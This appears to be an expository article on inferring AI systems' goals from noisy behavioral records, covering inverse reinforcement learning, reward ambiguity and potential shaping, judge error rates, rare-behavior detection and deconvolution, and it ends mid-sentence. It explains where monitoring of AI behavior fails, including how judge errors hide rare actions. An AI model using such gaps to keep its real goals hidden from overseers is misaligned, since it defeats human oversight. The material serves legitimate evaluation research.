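# How Observation Noise Changes What Behavior Can Reveal About an AI System's Goals

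## What it means to infer goals from noisy behavior

Goal inference means trying to work out an agent's goals from its behavior. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s. Computer scientists followed around 2000, calling it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and studying drivers, pilots and robots. Researchers now study AI systems too, because the goal a system has after training may differ from the one its designers intended, and behavior is often the only evidence available. Records of that behavior contain errors. Sometimes an observer can overcome them by collecting more records. Whether errors can also make it impossible to find an answer that error-free records would have given depends on the kind of error and the kind of goal.

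Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring goals from behavior to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who sees only a controller's optimal decisions can recover the cost function behind them. Modern methods work at scale in some settings. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, say they believe this is the largest published application.

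There is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Part of the difficulty, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains by comparison with animals, is that researchers lack a starting point. A biologist can assume that an animal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating and will usually be right, but nobody has a comparable short list for a language model.

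### Situations, policies and reward functions

The standard model cuts an agent's activity into steps. At each step the agent is in a situation (the technical literature says "state"), picks an action, and lands in a new situation with a probability that depends on both. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number r(s, a) to each situation s and action a. An agent that pursues this reward follows the policy that makes the expected value of

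r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

as large as possible, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later.

A reward function here is a compact description of what the agent's choices favor, and the agent need not actually receive a reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the function is useful because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function still separates good choices from bad ones.

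Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or a sample of behavior, and searches for a reward function that accounts for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and searches for a policy. Many of the methods that Arora and Doshi survey share one loop. The program guesses a reward function, computes the best policy under it, compares that policy with the recorded behavior, adjusts the guess to shrink the difference, and repeats until the two agree closely enough. The guess usually has a fixed form, most often a weighted sum of features, so the program only has to find the weights. One well-known early case used 24 features and the behavior of an expert helicopter operator.

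In principle, an observer can identify an agent's goal from its behavior if certain conditions hold. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design the new environments in which the agent acts. The agent must maximize its reward perfectly and keep the same goal in those environments. Arghal and colleagues, who list these conditions, think they are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

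Observers want to learn conventions as well as goals. A convention is an arbitrary rule that agents share in order to coordinate, where another rule would have worked as well. This account comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates with two people who want to dine together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Once each expects the other at Luigi's, neither has a reason to go to Fabio's, though it would have suited them equally well. An observer who knows that they want to meet can learn where only from their behavior.

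Language models form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both agents' scores rose if the letters matched. The instructions did not mention a population. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how the network of contacts and the length of memory affect whether such groups converge or fragment. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single individual can have conventions, which coordinate its past and future selves. An AI agent that names its working files by a fixed scheme, so that later runs can find them, would be a plausible example.

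### Recording noise, decision noise and systematic error

Suppose an AI system screens requests, and an automatic judge (a second language model) logs each transcript as "approved" or "declined". If the system declines a request in a roundabout sentence and the judge logs it as "approved", the error is recording noise, meaning that the record differs from what the system did. If the same request arrives twice and the system approves it once and declines it once because it draws its answers partly at random, the log is accurate both times. The variation is decision noise, which is randomness in the system's own choices. If the judge logs "approved" whenever a refusal opens with thanks, the error is systematic. Because it recurs under the same circumstances, collecting more records of the same kind won't remove it.

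Real judges make errors of both sorts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer among their systematic errors, on top of ordinary false positives and false negatives. Even the ordinary errors need not cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Give the approval log a judge with those error rates, and a system that approves half of all requests will appear to approve 60 percent of them (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). The general formula, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), is

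recorded rate = θ q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where θ is the true rate, q₁ the chance that the judge recognizes an approval and q₀ the chance that it recognizes a refusal.

Decision noise is just as common. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions, and finds that the first is typically larger when two models take the same test. Wang also notes that observers of language models have an advantage over observers of people, because they can ask a model the same question again from a fresh start, whereas a person remembers having answered.

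In the standard model, a perfect maximizer always takes the same action in the same situation, barring ties, but real decision makers do not. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat the agent as perfectly consistent and assume it responds to something the observer cannot see, so its choices only look random from outside. IRL researchers more often assume that the agent itself has a preference for randomness. Under the usual assumptions, both approaches lead to the same formula for the probability of each action, so behavior alone will not show which explanation is correct. That formula is the one behind Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value.

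An agent's own systematic errors make its goals harder to infer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which differs between runs. This split requires a known target, which the correct answers to the paper's test questions provide. An observer who is still trying to infer the goal has no such target. They can measure the variance by running the system repeatedly, but cannot tell whether the consistent part of its behavior is a mistake or an aim.

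Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Random errors would be unlikely to favor the key so strongly. The tendency to move toward the key could be a bias in how the model plans or a minor goal, and the recorded moves fit either explanation.

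### An approval log with a hidden rule

A simplified version of the approval log is enough to illustrate the main issues. Each request has n yes-or-no features, such as whether the requester has verified their identity and whether the request touches customer data. The observer sees every request's features and its log entry, "approved" or "declined". These are passive records, meaning that the observer did not choose the requests; a request that the observer sets as a test is a query. The system always follows its rule, but a recording error flips each entry with probability η = 0.1, independently of the request and of every other entry.

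The hidden rule is either a weighted sum or a parity rule. Under a weighted sum, each feature of a request adds or subtracts points, and the system approves when the total is above zero. For example, if a verified identity counts +3, a manager's sign-off +2 and customer data −4, a verified requester gets the customer data with a sign-off (3 + 2 − 4 = 1) but not without one (3 − 4 = −1). Under a parity rule, the system approves when an odd number of features from a hidden list, perhaps the third, eighth and eleventh, are present. Adding any listed feature reverses the decision, so no feature consistently favors approval or denial.

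Both rules can be expressed as reward functions. Discounting doesn't matter because no request affects the next. If approval earns the weighted total and refusal earns zero, the best policy is the weighted rule. If approval instead earns +1 for an odd count and −1 for an even one, and refusal again earns zero, the best policy is the parity rule. Parity is a strange thing to want, but it is easier to imagine as a convention. For example, two machines that add a check digit to their messages must agree on whether the number of ones should be odd or even, and either choice would work.

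At this error rate, someone who knew the rule perfectly would disagree with one log entry in ten. If the same request came up five times, the majority entry would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But with n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ possible requests, and if they arrive at random, a log of a million entries will almost certainly contain no request twice. The observer therefore cannot average out the noise for each request and has to pool evidence across different requests, which requires some assumption about the form of the rule.

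The log also doesn't show whether the errors came from the judge or the system. If the judge were perfect and the system made errors one time in ten, again at random, the entries would have exactly the same statistics. If both made errors at that rate, 18 percent of entries would disagree with the rule, slightly less than the sum of the two rates because some errors cancel.

### Three senses of "harder"

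Noise can make a goal harder to infer by leaving it unidentifiable, by raising the sample cost, or by making the computation infeasible.

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Cao and colleagues separate two tasks: estimating the policy from records, and inferring the reward function from the policy. With accurate records, counting is enough for the first task in the long run, because the share of occasions on which the agent took a given action in a given situation converges on the true probability. More counting doesn't help with the second task if two reward functions produce the same policy. Noise creates a similar problem when it makes two different rules generate statistically identical logs. In the extreme case, η = 0.5, every entry in the approval log is a coin toss, so the log contains no information about the rule.

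Sample complexity is the number of records an observer needs to reach a given accuracy. Noise nearly always raises it, but the size of the increase can depend on the number of features. If noise triples the number of records needed, whether there are ten features or a thousand, the inference is slower but otherwise unchanged. But if the number of records grew in proportion to the number of features without noise, and noise makes it double with each added feature, the inference becomes impractical when there are many features.

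A log may contain enough information to single out one rule even if no practical program can find it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that computer scientists judge a program's efficiency by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. A program is considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A program whose steps grow like 2ⁿ takes exponential time and is considered inefficient. Suppose there are 100 features and a computer performs a billion steps per second. A method that needs n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, and adding one feature increases that time by about 3 percent. Searching through every possible parity list needs at least 2ⁿ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years, and each added feature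 doubles that time.

The line between polynomial and exponential time is an imperfect guide to which programs are practical. Aaronson concedes that a program taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, though such cases have been rare enough that the convention stuck. What n counts also matters. Arora and Doshi note that the time to solve the standard model is polynomial in the number of situations, which is itself exponential in the number of components that describe them. With n yes/no features there are 2ⁿ situations, so a method that visits every one is already impractical at n = 100, with or without noise. For the approval log, then, "polynomial" has to mean polynomial in the number of features.

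From here on, an inference is "qualitatively harder" if noise makes the goal unidentifiable, makes a feasible computation infeasible, or changes how the number of records needed grows with n. Multiplying that number by a constant does not count. The most likely example of noise making a computation infeasible is the parity version of the approval log, which computer scientists call learning parity with noise.

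## What noiseless behavior leaves undetermined

Even if an agent never makes mistakes and an observer knows which action it takes in every situation, the observer usually can't work out the agent's reward function. This is true even when the observer also knows how the environment responds to each action and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Any judgment about the effect of noise should therefore count only the ambiguity that noise adds to this error-free case.

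### Many reward functions fit one policy

A reward function that assigns the same value to every situation and action is consistent with any record of behavior, because every choice earns the same reward and is therefore optimal. This is the extreme case of what Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal.

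Ng and Russell also described this set exactly. A policy is optimal when the agent cannot do better by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward for each situation. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between situations under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each situation under the policy, and the first bracket compares where the policy leads with where action a would lead. Since these inequalities are linear in R, observing the policy rules out the reward functions that violate any of them and leaves a whole region, which always includes constant rewards.

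Watching for longer does not remove them. Amin and Singh point out that a method guaranteed to recognize an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agents with real goals, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly as they do. They therefore accept any answer about an indifferent agent and require the method to be right about all the others. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the observer, and the observed behavior fits every other reward function in the region just as well.

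Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. In every environment, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same optimal policies as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh set this kind aside as superficial and give a maze as an example of the kind that matters. From any starting square, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever one of the shortest paths to x allows. Both explanations fit the agent's policy in this maze, but moving the walls could show which is right.

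The approval log also leaves part of the system's goals undetermined. In the weighted version, swapping the points for a verified identity (+3) and a manager's sign-off (+2), while leaving customer data at −4, would not change the system's decision on any of the eight combinations of the three features. The system requires both credentials if a request touches customer data and at least one otherwise. An error-free log of every possible request would reveal this rule, but not which credential counts for more. In the parity version, such a log would reveal the hidden list of features but not how much the system gains from a correct approval, since a gain of 1 and a gain of 100 lead to the same decisions.

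### Comparing sources of data

How much a record of behavior leaves undetermined depends on the kind of record. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare kinds of record by treating each data source as a function f. This function takes a reward function R and returns the data that an agent with that reward would produce in the limit of infinitely many observations. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same equivalence class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), so no amount of data from that source can tell them apart.

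One source can then be better than another in a precise sense. Source f is "no more ambiguous than" source g, written f ≤ g, if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. Whenever g can separate two reward functions, so can f, which means that the classes of f are at least as fine as those of g.

The same definition also determines whether an ambiguity matters for the observer's purpose. Suppose the observer needs a reward function only to compute the best policies in a certain environment, and let g be the function that maps each reward function to its best policies there. Any reward function with the same best policies as the true one will do, so data from f are sufficient exactly when f ≤ g.

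Data computed from another source's data are at least as ambiguous as the original. This applies to recording noise when a judge flips each entry with a fixed probability, because the long-run statistics of the faulty log can be computed from those of the accurate log. Such errors can therefore merge equivalence classes but cannot split them. The argument does not cover decision noise, because decision noise changes what the agent does.

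Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked by ambiguity, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

Even error-free data can leave preferences undetermined. Suppose a person ranks complete courses of events without mistakes, placing A above B and B above C. The ranking does not show whether the person would prefer B for certain or an even chance of A or C. When outcomes depend on luck, the best policy may depend on that preference. Skalse and colleagues find that flawless rankings are therefore not generally enough to compute an optimal policy.

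For an optimal policy as the source of data, they describe the equivalence class in full, and their theorem works as a recipe for building every reward function in it:

1. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each situation s, to serve as its long-run value.
2. For each action the agent takes in s, set the reward so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next situation equals Ψ(s).
3. For each action the agent never takes in s, choose any reward that makes this sum smaller than Ψ(s).

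With 10 situations and 4 actions, a reward function of the form r(s, a) consists of 40 numbers. If the agent has a single best action in each situation, the observer can apply the recipe with any 10 values and any 30 positive shortfalls. An observer who sees the whole policy can therefore rule out some combinations of the 40 numbers but can't determine any of them.

The theorem assumes that when several actions are equally good, the agent takes each of them some of the time. This rules out a constant reward for any agent that avoids some actions entirely, because a constant reward would make the agent indifferent and it would sometimes take every action. The assumption is convenient but not obvious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an optimal agent breaks ties by any other rule, its policy is not always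 enough to determine even which policies are optimal for it.

The recipe also assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A record of actual behavior covers only the situations the agent visits, and an optimal agent may avoid large parts of its environment. The observer can infer little about the rewards in those parts beyond the fact that they are too low to make going there worthwhile.

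### Potential shaping

One way of changing a reward function without changing the optimal policy deserves a closer look, because it shows how different two equivalent rewards can be. Let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next situation s′ as well as on the current situation and action. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation, with zero for situations where the activity ends. Potential shaping replaces R₁ with

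R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, an agent can be at the start, at a halfway point, or at the end. From the start, it can go directly to the end or stop at the halfway point first. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Under R₁, the direct trip earns 1, the step from the start to the halfway point earns 0, and the step from there to the end earns 2. The detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the agent takes it.

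If the halfway point has a potential of 20 and the other two situations have a potential of 0, the reward for reaching the halfway point becomes 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the reward for leaving it becomes 2 − 20 = −18. The direct trip still earns 1, and the detour is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 18 = 1.8.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 1 | 1 |
| Start to halfway point | 0 | 18 |
| Halfway point to end | 2 | −18 |
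| Discounted value of the detour | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The agent behaves identically under both reward functions, but a person reading them as descriptions of a goal would reach opposite conclusions. Under R₁, the halfway point has no value in itself, and the agent passes through it to collect a reward on the final step. R₂ rewards the agent for reaching the halfway point and penalizes it for the final step.

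The trick works in environments of any size because the added terms cancel. The agent gains potential on entering a situation and loses the same potential on leaving, with the factor γ correcting for the one-step delay. Over a whole path, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting situation. Every path from s₀ shifts by this same amount, so their order does not change.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Conversely, they proved that any other kind of change may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes something further about the environment. An observer of a single known environment has this further information, which enlarges the equivalence class because a reward function only has to produce the observed policy in that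 environment. The recipe above generates this larger class.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not affect predictions of what the agent will do in the environment where it has already been watched, because all the reward functions in the class have the same optimal policies there. The observer can also predict confidently in a new situation if the same action is best under every reward function in the class.

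Suppose the approval system later has time for only one of two requests, neither of which touches customer data. One has a verified identity and a sign-off, and the other has only a verified identity. In the log, the system approves requests with only a sign-off, so a sign-off must carry positive weight, and every weighted sum that fits the log favors the request with both credentials. But if one request has only a verified identity and the other only a sign-off, the log doesn't determine which the system would choose. It fits weights of 3 for a verified identity and 2 for a sign-off, which favor the verified request, but it also fits weights of 2 and 3, which favor the signed-off one. The first prediction also depends on knowing that the reward is a weighted sum. If each combination of features could have any reward, a request with both credentials might be worth less than a request with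 one.

A similar problem arises when the agent's preferred policy becomes unavailable. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal policy does not generally reveal how the agent ranks the remaining policies. The exception is an environment with only one situation and two actions.

Small changes in the environment can also matter a great deal. Suppose the agent in the three situations cares slightly more about the future, with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9. Under R₁, the detour is now worth 1.9, and the agent still takes it. Under R₂, the detour is worth 18 − 0.95 × 18 = 0.9, less than the direct trip's 1. An observer who had settled on R₂ would wrongly predict the direct trip. The larger the potential, the smaller the change in discounting needed to reverse the choice.

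Changes in how actions work expose a different ambiguity. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. When it tries to go right, it lands on the square to the right or on one of the two right-hand diagonal squares, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward, R₁, gives +1 for any rightward move, diagonals included, −1 for any leftward move, and 0 for moves straight up or down. A second reward, R₂, gives −1 for a move straight to the right and +2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 on average under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The agent's behavior on the slippery grid therefore can't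 distinguish the two rewards. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes where the agent intends, an agent with R₁ heads right and an agent with R₂ heads left.

Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. They use a distance from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two reward functions rank policies. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in one situation, every equivalence class of the standard models contains pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes.

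These are worst-case results, and one can fairly object that nobody would propose some of these rewards. R₁ looks like a more natural account of the three-situation trip than R₂, with its matching 18 and −18. Skalse and Abate note that if true rewards are likely to be simple and the observer looks for simple ones, the inferred reward may be close to the true one with high probability. The inference would then be reasonable in practice, but it would rely on the preference for simplicity to choose between rewards that the behavior cannot distinguish. That preference becomes less dependable when the observer must also infer the agent's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that the result about changed transition probabilities depends on letting the reward vary with the next situation. If the reward depends only on the current situation and action, the construction on the slippery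 grid is impossible, although the example with the changed discount factor still works.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

So far the observer has known how the environment works and has assumed that the agent knows it too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies whether an agent's behavior in one environment shows what it will do in another. Here the observer can see the quantity that the agent is trying to maximize, but not the agent's beliefs about what causes what.

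Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a causal world model, and the agent picks whichever decision has the highest expected utility in that model. They also make an assumption that favors the observer, which they call grounding. For every decision available to the agent, the probabilities of its consequences in the agent's world model match the true probabilities in the original environment. Trying each decision in that environment would therefore reveal no error in the agent's beliefs. They consider this assumption reasonable for a system trained in that environment by reinforcement learning.

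Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients with a certain disease. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, represented by a marker of 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Types 1 and 4 naturally have a marker of 1, and the others have 0. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds and how success correlates with the marker. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's marker to 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

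Two world models fit everything the AI has learned. They differ only in what they predict for some patients who take the second drug.

| Patient type | Natural marker | First model, with the drug | Second model, with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only B works | Only B works |
| 2 | 0 | Neither works | Only A works |
| 3 | 0 | Only B works | Only A works |
| 4 | 1 | Both work | Both work |
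| 5 | 0 | Only B works | Only A works |
| Success rate of A | | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B, and an AI with the second will choose A. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose markers are naturally 1, because the records from before the drug cover patients like them. They differ about patients whose markers the drug changes, and those records contain no such cases.

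Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in the new environment. In the simplest version, outcomes are good or bad and the agent gets no further information about the individual case. For the patients whose marker already had the new value, the observer knows how each treatment turned out. For everyone else, the observer must allow for any result. The worst case for treatment B is that it fails for all of these unknown patients, and the best case for treatment A is that it succeeds for all of them. The observer can rule out A if the worst case for B is still better than the best case for A, that is, if

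P(marker 1 and success, under B) + P(marker 1 and failure, under A) > 1.

In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so A remains possible. The corresponding sum for ruling out B is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. No set of outcomes could have been decisive, because only 40 percent of patients naturally have a marker of 1, which limits each term to 0.4 and the sum to 0.8. Prediction works when the new environment resembles something common in the old one. For example, 90 percent of patients might have a marker of 1. If 80 percent of all patients had that marker and succeeded under B, and 50 percent had it and failed under A, the sum would be 1.3, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

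The condition is both necessary and sufficient. If it fails for every alternative to a decision, one can construct a world model that fits all the data and makes that decision at least as good as each alternative. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and the agent knows this too, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier behavior was. Records from several environments help, provided the agent's beliefs are correct in all of them.

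Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues calculate the lowest possible advantage of B over A, measured as a difference in success rates. Under exact grounding, this lower bound is −0.4, the difference in the second model. If the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the bound falls to −0.55. The observer may also be wrong about what the AI is maximizing. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90 percent of the cases where the measured outcome is good. The bound then becomes −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the bound becomes −1, the lowest value a difference in success rates can take, so the records are useless for setting a lower bound.

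Some questions about an agent's aims stay open even when the environment does not change. Under one definition, an agent's decisions are fair if it believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behavior of a grounded agent is compatible with this belief and also with large departures from it. Fairness in this sense depends on what the agent believes would have happened in cases that did not occur.

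These limits are also limits on what an observer can guarantee. An observer who knows something about the agent's particular world model may be able to predict its behavior well even where the general condition fails. Bellot and colleagues show, for example, that knowing which hidden causes are absent narrows the range of possible choices. Such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the behavioral records.

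More records of the same kind would not help, because both sets of results already assume exact probabilities. Skalse and his co-authors start from the agent's true policy, and Bellot and colleagues start from the true distribution of consequences for each decision. If a hospital added a million error-free cases to the medical AI's history, but none of the patients had taken the second drug, the two world models would still fit equally well.

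## Recording errors at a known rate

Suppose the judge behind the approval log flips each entry with a probability η that the observer knows, independently of the request and of every other entry. Take any group of requests, and let p be the share that the system really approves. Since the judge is as likely to misread an approval as a refusal, the general formula for the long-run recorded rate q becomes

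q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p,

and the observer can solve for the true share:

p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

With η = 0.1, a recorded share of 58 percent means a true share of 60 percent. In a short log, the formula can give impossible answers. If only 8 percent of the entries are recorded as "approved", the estimate is −2.5 percent, so the observer has either an unlucky sample or the wrong value of η.

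Each q corresponds to exactly one p. Two reward functions that lead to different approval rates for some request therefore produce different logs in the long run, so the errors do not merge any equivalence classes. The observer still cannot tell whether a verified identity counts for more than a manager's sign-off, but could not tell from an error-free log either.

The same reasoning covers more than two actions. Suppose a table M has a column for each action, listing the probability of every possible record when the agent takes that action. If the agent takes its actions with probabilities p, the records have probabilities Mp. The equivalence classes stay the same if different distributions of behavior always give different distributions of records. When the agent can mix its actions in any proportion, this holds exactly when no column of M is a linear combination of the others. A judge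 with two unequal error rates usually meets this condition. For the judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, the true rate of right answers is (recorded rate − 0.3)/0.6.

A record can fail the condition even if it has no random errors. Suppose the system can also pass a request to a human, and the judge always logs this as "declined". Two columns of the table are then identical. A system that refuses 30 percent of requests and one that passes the same 30 percent to a human produce the same log, so no number of entries will show which option the system prefers.

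A less obvious failure occurs if the judge logs these handovers as "approved" half the time and "declined" the other half. All three columns differ, but the third is the average of the first two, so a system that hands over every request of some kind looks exactly like one that approves or declines each of them at random with equal probability. The problem disappears if the observer knows that the system always treats identical requests identically, because that rules out random choice.

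### The price in records

Correcting for errors magnifies the sampling error. With N records, the recorded share has a variance of q(1 − q)/N, and dividing by 1 − 2η turns this into

q(1 − q) / (N(1 − 2η)²),

compared with p(1 − p)/N for an error-free log. When p is close to one half, so is q, and the observer needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many records for the same accuracy.

| Error rate η | Factor | Records for a standard error of one percentage point |
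|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3,900 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 62,500 |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 |

The factor becomes very large as η approaches one half, but it does not depend on the number of features. This kind of noise therefore slows the inference without making it qualitatively harder.

The factor is larger when p is far from one half. If the system approves only 5 percent of some group of requests, an error-free log varies little from sample to sample, and most of the variation in the noisy log comes from the judge's errors. At η = 0.1, the observer needs about four times as many records as with an error-free log, up from 1.6 times when p is one half, and the factor keeps growing as p shrinks.

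### Counterexamples and rare behavior

In an error-free log, one entry can refute a hypothesis. For example, a single approval of a customer-data request that has no sign-off refutes the hypothesis that the system never approves such requests. But if the judge flips one entry in ten, about a tenth of the entries for such requests will read "approved" even if the hypothesis is true, so no finite set of entries can rule it out completely.

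Because any entry may be wrong, the observer has to weigh the evidence. When two rules disagree about a request, the entry favors one of them by odds of (1 − η)/η. At an error rate of η = 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1, and five such entries bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1 percent. At η = 0.4, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the observer needs about 130 entries to do the same. A program searching error-free data can discard a rule at its first failure, but with noisy data it has to find the rule with the best overall fit, which may be much harder to compute for parity rules.

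Losing decisive counterexamples matters most for rare behavior. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the set of reward functions compatible with an optimal policy depends on which actions the agent ever takes in a situation, and not on how often it takes them. An optimal agent takes an action only if no other action is better, so one sighting carries all the information. To see an action of probability π at least once, with a chance of failure of at most δ, the observer needs

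log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π))

records. For an action that occurs 0.1 percent of the time and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 3,000.

Now suppose the judge catches every real case but also flags 1 percent of the harmless records, and the observer knows this rate. A single flag doesn't prove that there is a real case, so the observer has to show that there are more flags than the judge's errors alone would produce. In 45,000 records, the judge will raise about 450 false alarms and flag about 45 real cases. The standard error of the total is about 22, so the excess of 45 is about two standard errors. The observer therefore needs at least roughly 45,000 records for modest confidence, 15 times as many as without noise.

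Even this comparison understates how many records the observer needs when the log is noisy. With 45,000 records, the excess falls short of two standard errors about half the time. The observer needs about 140,000 records to reach that threshold with 95 percent probability, the same probability as in the error-free case.

The gap widens as the behavior becomes rarer. For an action that occurs 0.01 percent of the time, the number of records needed without recording errors rises tenfold, to 30,000. With recording errors, the number needed for two standard errors rises almost a hundredfold, to about 4 million, because it grows in proportion to 1/π² rather than 1/π. The observer must also know the judge's error rate very precisely, because a false-alarm rate of 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent would account for the whole excess.

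If the original transcripts still exist, it is much easier to have a person read every one the judge flags. The judge flags about 33 of 3,000 records, of which about three are correctly flagged.

### Measurements on a continuous scale

Correcting known errors can require far more data when the agent's behavior varies along a continuous scale. Suppose the approval system also sets a credit limit for each customer, and the observer's instrument adds a normally distributed (Gaussian) error with known variance to each limit. Statisticians call the problem of estimating the distribution of the true limits deconvolution. The statistician Aurore Delaigle gives the example of estimating how the usual intake of a nutrient varies across a population.

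The correction works in principle. A distribution has a characteristic function φ(t), which breaks it down into waves of different frequencies t. Low frequencies describe its broad shape and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as narrow peaks. When the error is independent of the true value, the characteristic functions multiply:

φ_recorded(t) = φ_true(t) × φ_error(t).

For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, the last factor is exp(−σ²t²/2), which is never zero, so the observer can divide by it. Different true distributions therefore always give different distributions of records, and no equivalence classes merge.

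With N records, the estimate of φ_recorded(t) has a sampling error of roughly 1/√N at every frequency, and dividing by φ_error(t) multiplies that sampling error by exp(σ²t²/2). Beyond a frequency of about √(ln N)/σ, the corrected estimate is mostly noise. That limit is 2.6/σ for a thousand records and 3.7/σ for a million, so a thousand times as many records extend the usable range of frequencies by only 41 percent.

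The statisticians Raymond Carroll and Peter Hall found in 1988 that no method can do substantially better when the errors are Gaussian. Fan (1991), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems*, extended the result to other kinds of error and summed up the pattern as "the smoother, the harder". An earlier technical report with almost the same title, Fan (1988), derives the rates. If all the observer knows about the true density is that its second derivative stays within certain bounds, the best achievable error at a given point shrinks as follows:

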